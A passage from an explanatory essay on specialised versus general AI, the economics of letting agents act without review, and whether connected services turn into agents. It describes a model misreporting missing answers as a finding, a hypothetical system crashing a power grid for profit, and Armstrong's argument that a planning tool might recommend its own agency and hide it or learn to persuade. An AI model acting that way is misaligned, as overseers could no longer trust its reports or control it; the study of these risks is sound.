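documents. Suppose the general model costs 3 cents per document, the specialist costs a thirtieth as much, and building it costs $290,000. Each document then saves 2.9 cents, so N is 10 million. A web browser that translates 10 million pages a day would recover the cost in a day. A law firm with 100,000 documents a year would need a century.

The firm doesn't have a century to earn back the specialist's cost, because a better general model will probably arrive within months. If the specialist hasn't paid for itself by then, its developers have to start again from the new model and pay part of F a second time. XCON's owners had the same difficulty when DEC's products kept changing, but developers now have to keep up with progress in AI as well as changes in the business.

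Developers can make specialised models worthwhile for smaller customers by sharing the cost. Alibaba has published Lumen for anyone to download, so the law firm could use it without paying for its training. General models also make specialised models cheaper to build, by writing their training examples and grading their answers. Gowda et al. (2026) describe a WMT contest in which teams try to make a general model smaller and cheaper while preserving its ability to translate.

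All this favours specialised systems for tasks that people repeat millions of times in much the same form, such as translating web pages, reading invoices and filtering spam. General models have the advantage in the many jobs that each come up only occasionally, such as writing a twice-yearly report.

### Weather, mammograms, proteins and chess

Language models are well suited to translation and programming because people have written down much of what these tasks require. Other tasks depend on data that rarely appear in text. Specialised systems lead on several of these tasks, although in most cases they have beaten people or older software rather than general models.

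Google DeepMind's hurricane model learns from records of the atmosphere and past storms, which consist of measurements such as pressure and wind speed rather than sentences. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), AFP reported that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and was about as good at predicting their strength.

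The center's forecasters use the model as one source among several and issue the forecasts themselves, so the model is a tool as well as a narrow system. A language model could read all the center's past bulletins and still have little information for predicting the next storm, because the bulletins leave out most of the measurements they are based on.

The evidence for AI in breast-cancer screening is even stronger, because it comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, which helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. It caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload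 by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

The trial compared the software with radiologists, so it can't show that a general model would do worse. But a hospital choosing a system today has good evidence about this one and no comparable evidence about a general model. Collecting that evidence takes years, since researchers must wait to see which women develop cancer. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the general model several times. A specialised product that stays the same has an advantage wherever buyers need this kind of evidence.

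Predicting protein structure is another task that doesn't depend much on text. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from structures determined in the laboratory and from the sequences of related proteins. Scientists have published many papers about proteins, but they rarely describe each atom's position in words. A general model can still help a biologist choose a protein to study or interpret a result, and it can run AlphaFold to predict a structure.

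Chess programs can produce their own training data by playing against themselves, and the rules determine who won. Even if a general model learned to play as well as they do, it would need much more computing power to choose each move, and it could run a chess program instead.

Developers have already trained general models on images and sound as well as text, and they could add weather records or medical scans, so the form of the data is not a permanent barrier. Combining tasks in one model would help most if the tasks had something in common, as translation and legal writing do. A hurricane model seems unlikely to gain much from training on mammograms, and no results so far suggest that forecasters need a model that combines the two.

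### General systems that use narrow ones

People can use general and specialised systems together, and the planning results show how much they could gain by doing so. If the planner Scorpion Maidu, which takes little compute, tried all 360 problems first, it would solve 234 and leave 126 for Gemini. Together they would solve at least 279, the total from taking the better score in each domain. Plans are easy to check, so a bad plan from Gemini would be caught before it did any harm.

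Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire or Predict?*, combined the two more closely. Their system splits a large planning problem into smaller ones and gives each to the Fast Downward planner. The order of these smaller problems matters. Suppose block C is on top of block A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first satisfies part of the goal, but both then have to come off before A can move. The system looks for conflicts like this and removes them before it starts building.

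If the planner runs out of time on one of the smaller problems, the system queries a language model. Yu and his colleagues tried having the model either pick a promising action from those the rules allowed or predict a situation that the plan would have to pass through to reach the goal. Predicting situations worked better. In either case, the planner still had to find steps that obeyed the rules, so the language model's guesses could waste time but couldn't make the final plan invalid.

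Mathematicians use a similar division of labour. A proof checker is a narrow program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. It can't invent a proof or judge whether a theorem is interesting. A general model can invent proofs but sometimes makes mistakes, which the checker catches. A mathematician who trusts the checker can rely on a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because the checker would also accept a correct proof of a different one.

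This combination has produced some very large proofs. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to write the proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

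Narrow systems that check proofs or plans matter most when a mistake would be serious and hard for a person to notice. They become more valuable as general models improve, because the models produce far more work than people could check by hand. But these checkers exist only where people can state exactly what counts as correct. Nobody has written a program that can check whether a mammogram really shows cancer or whether a company's strategy is wise.

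General systems can also build narrow ones. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described an experiment in which 16 agents working in parallel wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The work took about two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Carlini designed the tests and the setup but did not write the compiler, which was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system. Backus's team took almost three years to write the first FORTRAN compiler, though they had no earlier compilers to learn from.

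The agents depended on an existing narrow system to find their mistakes. When Linux failed to run, they couldn't easily tell which of its thousands of files their compiler had got wrong. Carlini had them compile most of the files with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and only the rest with their own. If Linux then failed, the fault had to be in the files their compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow the search further.

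The finished compiler is an ordinary narrow program that anyone can run without a language model. It is worse than GCC, a specialised compiler that people had already spent decades improving. Even with its optimisations switched on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with optimisations switched off. FORTRAN's first customers had worried about the efficiency of compiled code, and GCC is still the better choice for a programmer who needs fast code. The agents' achievement is more relevant to jobs that have no good compiler, planner or translator, because a narrow system that once needed a team of experts may now cost a few thousand dollars to build.

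## What autonomy is worth and how much of it firms use

After choosing an AI system for a job, a company still has to decide whether to let it act without a person's approval. Gwern argued that the pressure to allow this never goes away, because human review causes most of the delay once everything else is fast. The strength of that pressure depends on how much autonomy is worth. Autonomy could be worth a great deal to a whole economy if agents can do every job, but to a single firm it may be worth less than the cost of one bad mistake.

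### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has published an estimate for a whole economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imagined versions of a rich country between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, powerful but narrow AI systems help people and never replace them. In Agent World, general AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and the country can run as many of them as its computers allow. Sytsma presents them as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

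Under these definitions, Tool World has narrow systems that only assist and Agent World has general systems that act, so comparing the two worlds can't separate the value of autonomy from the value of generality. A general chatbot that only gives advice, which is how many people use AI, doesn't fit neatly into either world.

AI can affect the economy by producing goods and services or by speeding up research. In Tool World, output Y depends on the stock of machines and buildings K, the level of technology A, and the number of human workers H:

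Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, and each does the work of w people:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + wN))^0.65

Sytsma lets w range from 1 to 10. Suppose a country has 100 workers and adds 20 agents that each do the work of five people. Its effective workforce doubles, and output rises by 57% even if its machines and technology stay the same. In Tool World, the workforce stays at 100 no matter how good the software gets.

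Research works in a similar way. Technology improves as researchers find new ideas, which become harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research, and each can do the work of one to 20 human researchers. If a country has 1,000 human researchers and tools make them 50% more productive, it has the equivalent of 1,500. If it instead adds 1,000 agents that each do the work of five human researchers, it has the equivalent of 6,000, and doubling the number of agents raises that to 11,000.

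The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the country owns. Sytsma assumes that the country spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on new hardware each year, and that hardware prices fall by 15% a year, so the same money buys about 26 times as much after 20 years. In the model, agents also become able to multiply themselves between 2026 and 2030, after which their number can grow faster than the hardware.

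Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. By 2045 its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs, agents needed a lot of hardware and weren't much better than people.

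### Why Agent World grows faster

The main result follows from the assumption that people do all the work and research in Tool World, so population growth limits economic growth. Sytsma assumes population growth slows from 0.7% a year in 2025 to 0.5% in 2045. The number of human researchers grows faster than the population because a growing share of people go into research, but it can't keep up with the number of agents, which multiply as computers get cheaper. Sytsma acknowledges this and calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising.

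Tool World's output is also held down by an assumption that Sytsma discusses less, which is that AI tools directly help only researchers. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft contracts in half the time adds nothing to output, because the equation counts only the number of workers and the level of technology, and only research can raise the level of technology. The benefit to researchers is also fixed for each run of the model, so the tools of 2045 help them no more than the tools of 2025. These assumptions are why two decades of AI tools raise output by only 3%. If a general chatbot made every worker 20% more productive, the same equation would give a rise of about 13%.

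Other assumptions favor Agent World. Sytsma assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. He also assumes that agents substitute perfectly for human workers and that the economy absorbs them without mass unemployment or political backlash. The model has no explicit limit on the number of agents that electricity supply can support. Sytsma acknowledges all this and notes that studies of current AI suggest it works alongside people more than it replaces them. If that remains true, the supply of people would still limit growth in Agent World.

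The estimate is therefore an upper limit on what agents could be worth if they worked as intended. It doesn't show that agents would be worth more than general tools, because Tool World has no general tools.

Sytsma also found that most of the benefit comes only when agents do nearly all the research. In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. In runs where they made up at least 90%, Agent World's annual growth rate was more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. A country that adopted agents cautiously and only in part would then gain little and have a strong reason to go further. But this depends on agents being able to do every part of research. If one essential step still needed people, it would limit the speed of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law.

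### A few extreme runs

The reported growth rates and the reported size of the economy don't seem to match. If Agent World grows by 5.8% a year for 20 years and Tool World by 2.0%, their ratio at the end is

(1.058 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 2.1,

which is well short of 3.6. With the median growth rates, the ratio is only about 1.65.

The difference comes from averaging. Because growth compounds, a run with very fast growth raises the average size of the economy far more than it raises the average growth rate. Suppose Agent World grows 2.3 points faster than Tool World in nine runs out of ten, and 17 points faster in the tenth. The average lead is 3.8 points, as in Sytsma's results. After 20 years, Agent World is about 1.6 times as large as Tool World in each of the nine runs and 22 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is 3.6.

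Sytsma's runs were more varied than this, and in some, Agent World's economy was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the average ratio across 1,000 runs by about 1. In the typical run, Agent World's economy ends up roughly two-thirds larger. That is still a huge gain for a country to give up, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

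Sytsma then estimated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a society's 2025 output for that society to prefer it, depending on how much it dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low threshold, since preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth more. But there was also a strong incentive to hurry. Letting agents start to multiply one year sooner was worth about 60% of annual output in the median run. For the United States, each month sooner would be worth about $1.4 trillion.

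No single company would receive all of that money or suffer all of the harm if something went wrong. Companies decide whether to use agents by looking at their own costs, usually one kind of task at a time.

### One firm's decision

Suppose an agent fails at a task with probability f, a failure costs the firm C, and it costs h to have a person review the agent's work. If the reviewer catches every mistake, letting the agent work alone saves money when

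f × C < h.

With f = 5% and h = $30, the break-even point is a failure that costs $600. A firm should drop the review if a failure costs $400, because the expected loss is only $20, and keep it if a failure costs $4,000, because the expected loss is $200. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, which makes reviews less valuable and raises the break-even point.

| Agent's failure rate | Autonomy pays if a failure costs less than |
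|---|---|
| 10% | $300 |
| 5% | $600 |
| 1% | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | $30,000 |

For the task with $4,000 failures, autonomy pays only if the agent fails less than 0.75% of the time.

Agents have more chances to fail on longer tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step and can't correct itself, it fails about 10% of the time on a ten-step task and 63% of the time on a hundred-step task. A firm can reduce the risk by having someone check the work every few steps. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes fail less often, and much of the recent progress on long software tasks depends on that ability.

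Firms can also review only part of the work. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and five of them go wrong. Each failure costs $1,000, and each review costs $30. Reviewing nothing costs $5,000 in failures, and reviewing everything costs $3,000. If a second program can pick out 20 suspicious tasks that include four of the five failures, reviewing those costs $600 and the missed failure costs $1,000, for a total of $1,600. The best choice here is to let the agent work alone on 80 tasks and review the other 20.

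The firm needs to know f for this calculation, and measuring it can be expensive. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.75% takes 400 tasks without a failure, which costs $12,000 at $30 per review. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks and costs $90,000. When the firm switches to a new model, it has to repeat much of this testing.

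### How firms used agents in 2025

In 2025, most firms kept agents under close control. Between April and November of that year, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or in trials (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Nearly three-quarters relied on people to check the results.

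At 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helped clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It could decide how to complete each task, but it couldn't change the order or set a different goal. Another agent investigated faults in a company's computer systems and wrote reports for engineers, but had no permission to change anything. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment where other software checked everything it produced.

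These are decomposed systems much like the ones Drexler described, except that most run on general models. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model without further training. They told Pan and colleagues that special training takes a lot of work and has to be repeated whenever the underlying model changes. So most of the agents had general abilities but narrow roles and only partial autonomy.

The survey gives little evidence that the need for speed is pushing firms to drop human review. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the teams interviewed ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. Teams reported that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. A firm that has already cut a day's work to an hour may not care much about saving another ten minutes by dropping the review. Only five of the 20 teams needed immediate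 responses, including two that built agents for spoken conversation.

Developers limited autonomy mainly because they didn't trust the agents to work correctly every time. When asked for their top priority, 38% chose technical performance, which included reliability, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Developers might have given less weight to legal problems than their companies' lawyers would. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks and left out projects that never reached users, so the percentages describe successful early adopters rather than firms in general.

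The teams used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which are now several generations old. If poor reliability was the main reason firms limited agents' autonomy, we would expect them to have allowed more of it as the models improved.

### Coding agents since then

Some programmers have let AI agents work for longer on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Over three months, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. These stretches came from the top 0.1% of sessions, so they show what the boldest users allowed and are weak evidence about ordinary users.

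The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic inferred from this that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. People may have needed time to learn what they could safely delegate. In about 20% of sessions, users let Claude Code carry out every action without asking for approval. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the study, reports that this share rises as users gain experience.

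Anthropic reported that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less supervision therefore didn't mean worse results, although Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well and the company sells it.

Use of coding agents has continued to grow. In a later report, Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

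The newest spending figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), show that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs were probably lower. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

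That is strong evidence that agents are valuable, but weaker evidence that their autonomy is. A researcher who directs ten agents and checks all their work might value them as highly as one who lets them work unsupervised.

OpenAI also measured how often agents complete research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

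Under the break-even rule, an agent that fails 54% of the time can still be worth running without supervision if failures are cheap. If a review costs $30, skipping it saves money as long as a failure costs less than about $56. A failed experiment that only wastes some computing time may well cost less than that, particularly if an automatic test detects the failure immediately, but faulty code in a product with millions of users will cost more.

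### How much AI companies delegate

The companies that build AI have the best access to agents and the most experience with them, so they might be the first to let agents work unsupervised. AI now writes most of these companies' code. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that the share at Google rose from about a quarter in October 2024 to half in late 2025 and three-quarters by spring 2026. But Google's engineers reviewed that code, so the figure measures how much typing AI has replaced, not how many decisions people have handed over to it.

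Google DeepMind's figures for October 2026, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), show that firms can use AI heavily while giving it little autonomy. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human contribution. The share that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and a person still reviewed every change before release.

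Two measurements aren't enough to predict how quickly the share will grow. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, agents will handle half of all changes by about the spring of 2030. If it instead grows by the same proportion each month, they will reach half around the start of 2028.

Anthropic has reported a much faster shift. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Led" means Claude carried out a task from beginning to end while people supervised. DeepMind counted changes to code, while Anthropic counted research and development work more broadly, so the figures don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much.

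The companies also disagree about how much all this speeds up research, the part of Sytsma's model that matters most in the long run. DeepMind's report found no significant acceleration, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. The company's internal measure of Gemini's abilities had risen about 30% faster since April, but the difference could have been due to chance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

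If METR is right, AI can greatly accelerate research while people still supervise it. A research team that directs and checks many agents would then have much of Agent World's speed while keeping Tool World's human control. Such a team wouldn't fit neatly into either of Sytsma's two worlds, and it would weaken the argument that a company has to remove people to benefit from agents.

DeepMind has started to let its agents run experiments on their own as well as write code. For these experiments, the agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and the company intends to increase that part, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). In some areas, they test hypotheses by building and training test models and evaluating the results. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs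 DeepMind, nonetheless said human oversight would remain essential. These experiments have fixed budgets and nobody outside the company sees the results, so a failure does little harm.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Programming is unusual because software can often check the result. Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of office work, using tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the standard they would apply to an employee's work. In October 2026, Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best met 65% of the requirements on average.

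A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Some of the mistakes were hard to spot without expert knowledge. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their length limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

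Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. A firm therefore can't judge from a high general score whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job.

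The choice of tasks makes the result look slightly worse for AI than it should. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that removes the tasks AI has mastered will keep finding that AI can't do the rest. The chart task also illustrates how autonomy spreads through an office. AI became reliable enough at one small part of the work for Epoch to delegate it, without anyone handing over a whole job.

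### Whether reliability and liability keep people in control

The best-known case that people will stay in control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. An agent that often makes expensive mistakes is a bad investment, and a firm that deploys one may have to pay for the damage. Firms therefore have reason to keep control even without new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be supervising AI.

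A firm can control an agent, in their sense, without having a person approve every action. It can restrict the agent's access, monitor it for unusual behaviour, or make sure someone can undo what it does. The agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews fit this description well. Pan and her colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, though they collected their data when agents were much less reliable.

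Error rates are falling, so firms can justify skipping review for more tasks. In the break-even rule, f is the error rate and C is the cost of an error, including liability. The error rate could fall far enough that f × C is less than the cost of review, even for expensive mistakes. OpenAI's agents failed at 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October. For many short tasks, the rate is already low enough to skip review.

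Review may also become more expensive. Hale (2026) reported in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that as agents write more code, the people who check it become the bottleneck. If finished work waits three days for a reviewer, the review costs $30 plus the cost of the delay. A firm can respond by hiring reviewers, having other AI systems do some of the checking, or checking less.

This reply is right about the direction of change, but it understates some of the obstacles. Firms tend to give better agents bigger jobs, so C can rise while f falls. A firm that trusted an agent to fix one file may later trust it to rebuild a whole system, where a mistake costs far more.

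Failures can also come all at once. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, fails at 0.1% of them, and each failure costs $4,000. If the failures are independent, the firm loses about $40,000 on an average day. Reviewing every task would cost $300,000 a day, so the firm saves a lot by trusting the agent. But if the agent works perfectly for 999 days and then gets every task wrong on the thousandth, the firm loses $40 million in one day. The average daily loss is the same, but a big bank could survive losing $40 million at once and a small insurer might not. Copies of one model often share weaknesses, so a firm can't assume their mistakes will be independent.

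Liability keeps people in control only if the firm pays for the damage. Suppose a mistake does $4,000 of damage, but $3,600 of it falls on customers who never find out or can't afford to sue. With a failure rate of 5%, the firm's expected loss is $20, so it saves money by dropping a $30 review that would have prevented $200 of harm on average. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for mistakes that are visible and easy to trace, such as a driverless car crash. It is much weaker for mistakes such as the unfair rejection of a job application, which the applicant has no way to recognise. How much autonomy firms allow will therefore depend partly on who the law holds responsible.

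### Where firms keep people involved

Firms are moving towards autonomy fastest in software and AI research. In both, an agent can often find out within minutes whether its work succeeded, and people can undo most of its mistakes. Both fields also have the best data, because the companies that sell agents measure their own staff. The published figures therefore probably make the whole economy look more autonomous than it is.

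The move is slower where nobody can check the work quickly. The team behind the insurance-approval agent told Pan and colleagues that they learned about its mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' treatment. A better model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the team would have to wait for those losses and delays to learn how many fewer, and by then there would be a newer model to test.

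Agents that deal with the public also have less freedom than those that work for a firm's employees. Just over half of the surveyed systems served employees, and interviewed teams said they had started with these because mistakes mattered less and someone was available to correct them. Systems for customers more often had a fixed sequence of actions and required a person's approval at critical points.

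People still set strategy, even at the companies that delegate the most. DeepMind's staff choose which research to pursue, design the structure of experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. This matches Drexler's expectation that competition would remove people from fast, routine decisions long before important ones.

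## Whether connected narrow systems turn into an agent

Firms can also end up with an agent by connecting narrow systems that each do part of a job. Suppose a shop that sells electric fans uses three services. A forecasting service predicts how many fans will sell at a given price. A pricing service proposes a few prices based on what rival shops charge. A purchasing service orders the number of fans someone enters. At first, a clerk carries results from one service to the next and decides what to do, so the shop has three tools rather than an agent.

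The owner then replaces the clerk with an orchestrator, a program that runs once a week with the target of making as much profit as possible. It has a memory of past weeks, feedback from actual sales, and permission to set prices and place orders. In the first week, the pricing service proposes $30, $35 and $40, and the forecasting service predicts sales of 100, 80 and 50 fans. The expected profits are $1,000, $1,200 and $1,000, so the orchestrator sets the price at $35 and orders 80 fans.

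A few weeks later, the shop's order happens to take the last of the wholesaler's stock. Rival shops run out, so this one sells all 80 fans at $40 and makes $1,600. If the orchestrator can search its records for what goes along with high profits, it will find this week and order every fan the wholesaler has before the next heatwave, even though nobody told it to leave rivals without stock. None of the three services could have produced this plan alone, and the orchestrator can't forecast sales or buy fans without them. But the whole system chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, which makes it an agent.

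### Which addition matters most

The owner added four things, and taking them away one at a time shows what each contributes.

| Without | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The profit target | Follows fixed steps, such as ordering the number forecast at the usual price |
| Permission to act | Recommends a price and an order to the manager |
| Memory | Picks the most profitable option each week but can't compare weeks |
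| Feedback | Follows its forecasts without finding out what sold |

The target matters most. A system with permission but no target is ordinary automation, like the software that has reordered supermarket stock for decades. The target also determines how the system uses its memory and feedback. If the owner had asked it to keep 80 fans in stock as cheaply as possible, it would have used the same records to find the cheapest wholesaler, and buying 300 fans would only have added to its costs.

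Permission to place orders without approval comes second. Without it, the manager would see an order for 300 fans and could ask why. But a manager who approves orders without reading them provides no more protection than automatic approval. Memory and feedback don't make the system an agent, but they let it find plans nobody had thought of.

### Drexler's reply

A system of AI components may have no goal as a whole, even if every component consistently pursues a goal of its own. Some people worried about AI have assumed that any set of capable AI systems will behave like one big agent, but Drexler considered the case for this extraordinarily weak.

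Voting is a simple example. Suppose three planning services each rank plans A, B and C, the first by cost, the second by speed and the third by quality.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Quality | C | A | B |

Two of the three rank plan A above plan B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. If the system chooses by majority vote, no set of scores for the plans can describe its choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

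Drexler added that people can design components that can't collude. A fixed program that handles one request and keeps no memory of it can't negotiate with another program or reciprocate later. Designers can limit each component to the information its task requires. The client can also consult a service's competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent. The fan shop could buy forecasts from two rival companies and have a fourth service look for unusual orders.

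This is a good answer to the claim that connected services must turn into an agent, but it is much weaker for the fan shop, where the owner has deliberately added a component that settles every disagreement by one standard. The voting services have no common goal only because nothing ranks their preferences, and a profit target would provide that ranking. The service that looks for unusual orders would help only if it could block an order without the orchestrator's approval.

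In his report, Drexler warns that connected services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says that how to avoid this needs further study. One difficulty is that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and thinks systems built to maximise money would be particularly hard to deal with. In one of his examples, a system with internet access makes money by betting that share prices will fall and then crashing a power grid.

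### Why people add memory and communication

Memory and communication may be optional, but people add them because they help. For example, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that Anthropic's early attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of these still needed proofs.

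Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, one of which led the others, and no researcher directing the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the first proof. The database doesn't account for all of that speedup, because the agents also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier work.

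That team had a goal, a memory, feedback from a proof checker and permission to edit the shared proof, so as a whole it was clearly an agent. But its goal ended once the proof was done, none of its members had internet access, and a separate program checked each command before it ran. People can therefore add memory and communication to a system and still limit its goal and permissions, as Drexler recommended.

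Whether they will is less certain, because each step towards an agent can be sensible by itself, and a business could end up with an agent without anyone deciding to build one. The fan shop's manager might approve 50 orders in a row without changing any, and then let orders under $2,000 go through automatically. Next, the manager might save the sales records to improve the forecasts, and finally set a profit target to avoid choosing between prices every week.

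### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's plan might be to turn the tool into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, which include the tool. If it is better than people at carrying out plans, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This plan becomes better as the tool becomes more capable.

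The recommendation could be less obvious, such as a complicated plan that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong added that, depending on its programming, the tool might have reason to hide this part of the plan.

Drexler's report offers a way to remove the reason for hiding it. Suppose the tool can recommend an honest plan that would make $1,200 but that the manager would follow only half the time, or a plan with more flattering promises that would make $1,000 and that the manager would follow 90% of the time. If developers train the tool to produce results, it scores each plan by

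P(followed) × profit if followed,

which gives $600 for the honest plan and $900 for the flattering one. The tool therefore learns to persuade. If developers score plans only by the profit they would make if followed, the honest plan wins and persuasion earns nothing.

But this doesn't answer Armstrong's main point. If the manager's delays cost the shop $200 a week, letting the system place its own orders could be the best plan even by the second measure. An honest human consultant might recommend the same thing. The tool could recommend this without wanting to become an agent, as long as it can consider plans that change its own role.

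In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool with a finite task, such as "do this and stop", would disobey its instructions if it created an agent that kept going. Armstrong replied that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still turn it into an agent. His reply is right about tools that write plans, but many narrow systems can't express such a plan. The forecasting service can return only a number, so it can't suggest that someone give it access to the bank account, but a general model that writes its advice in English could.

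Another reader thought it futile to speculate about how undefined systems might fail, and more useful to ask whether tools developed step by step from harmless earlier ones would suddenly change. Armstrong agreed that the real question was how far his simple example applied to actual systems. In practice, people began turning language models into agents on their own initiative.

### From AutoGPT to a patchwork of agents

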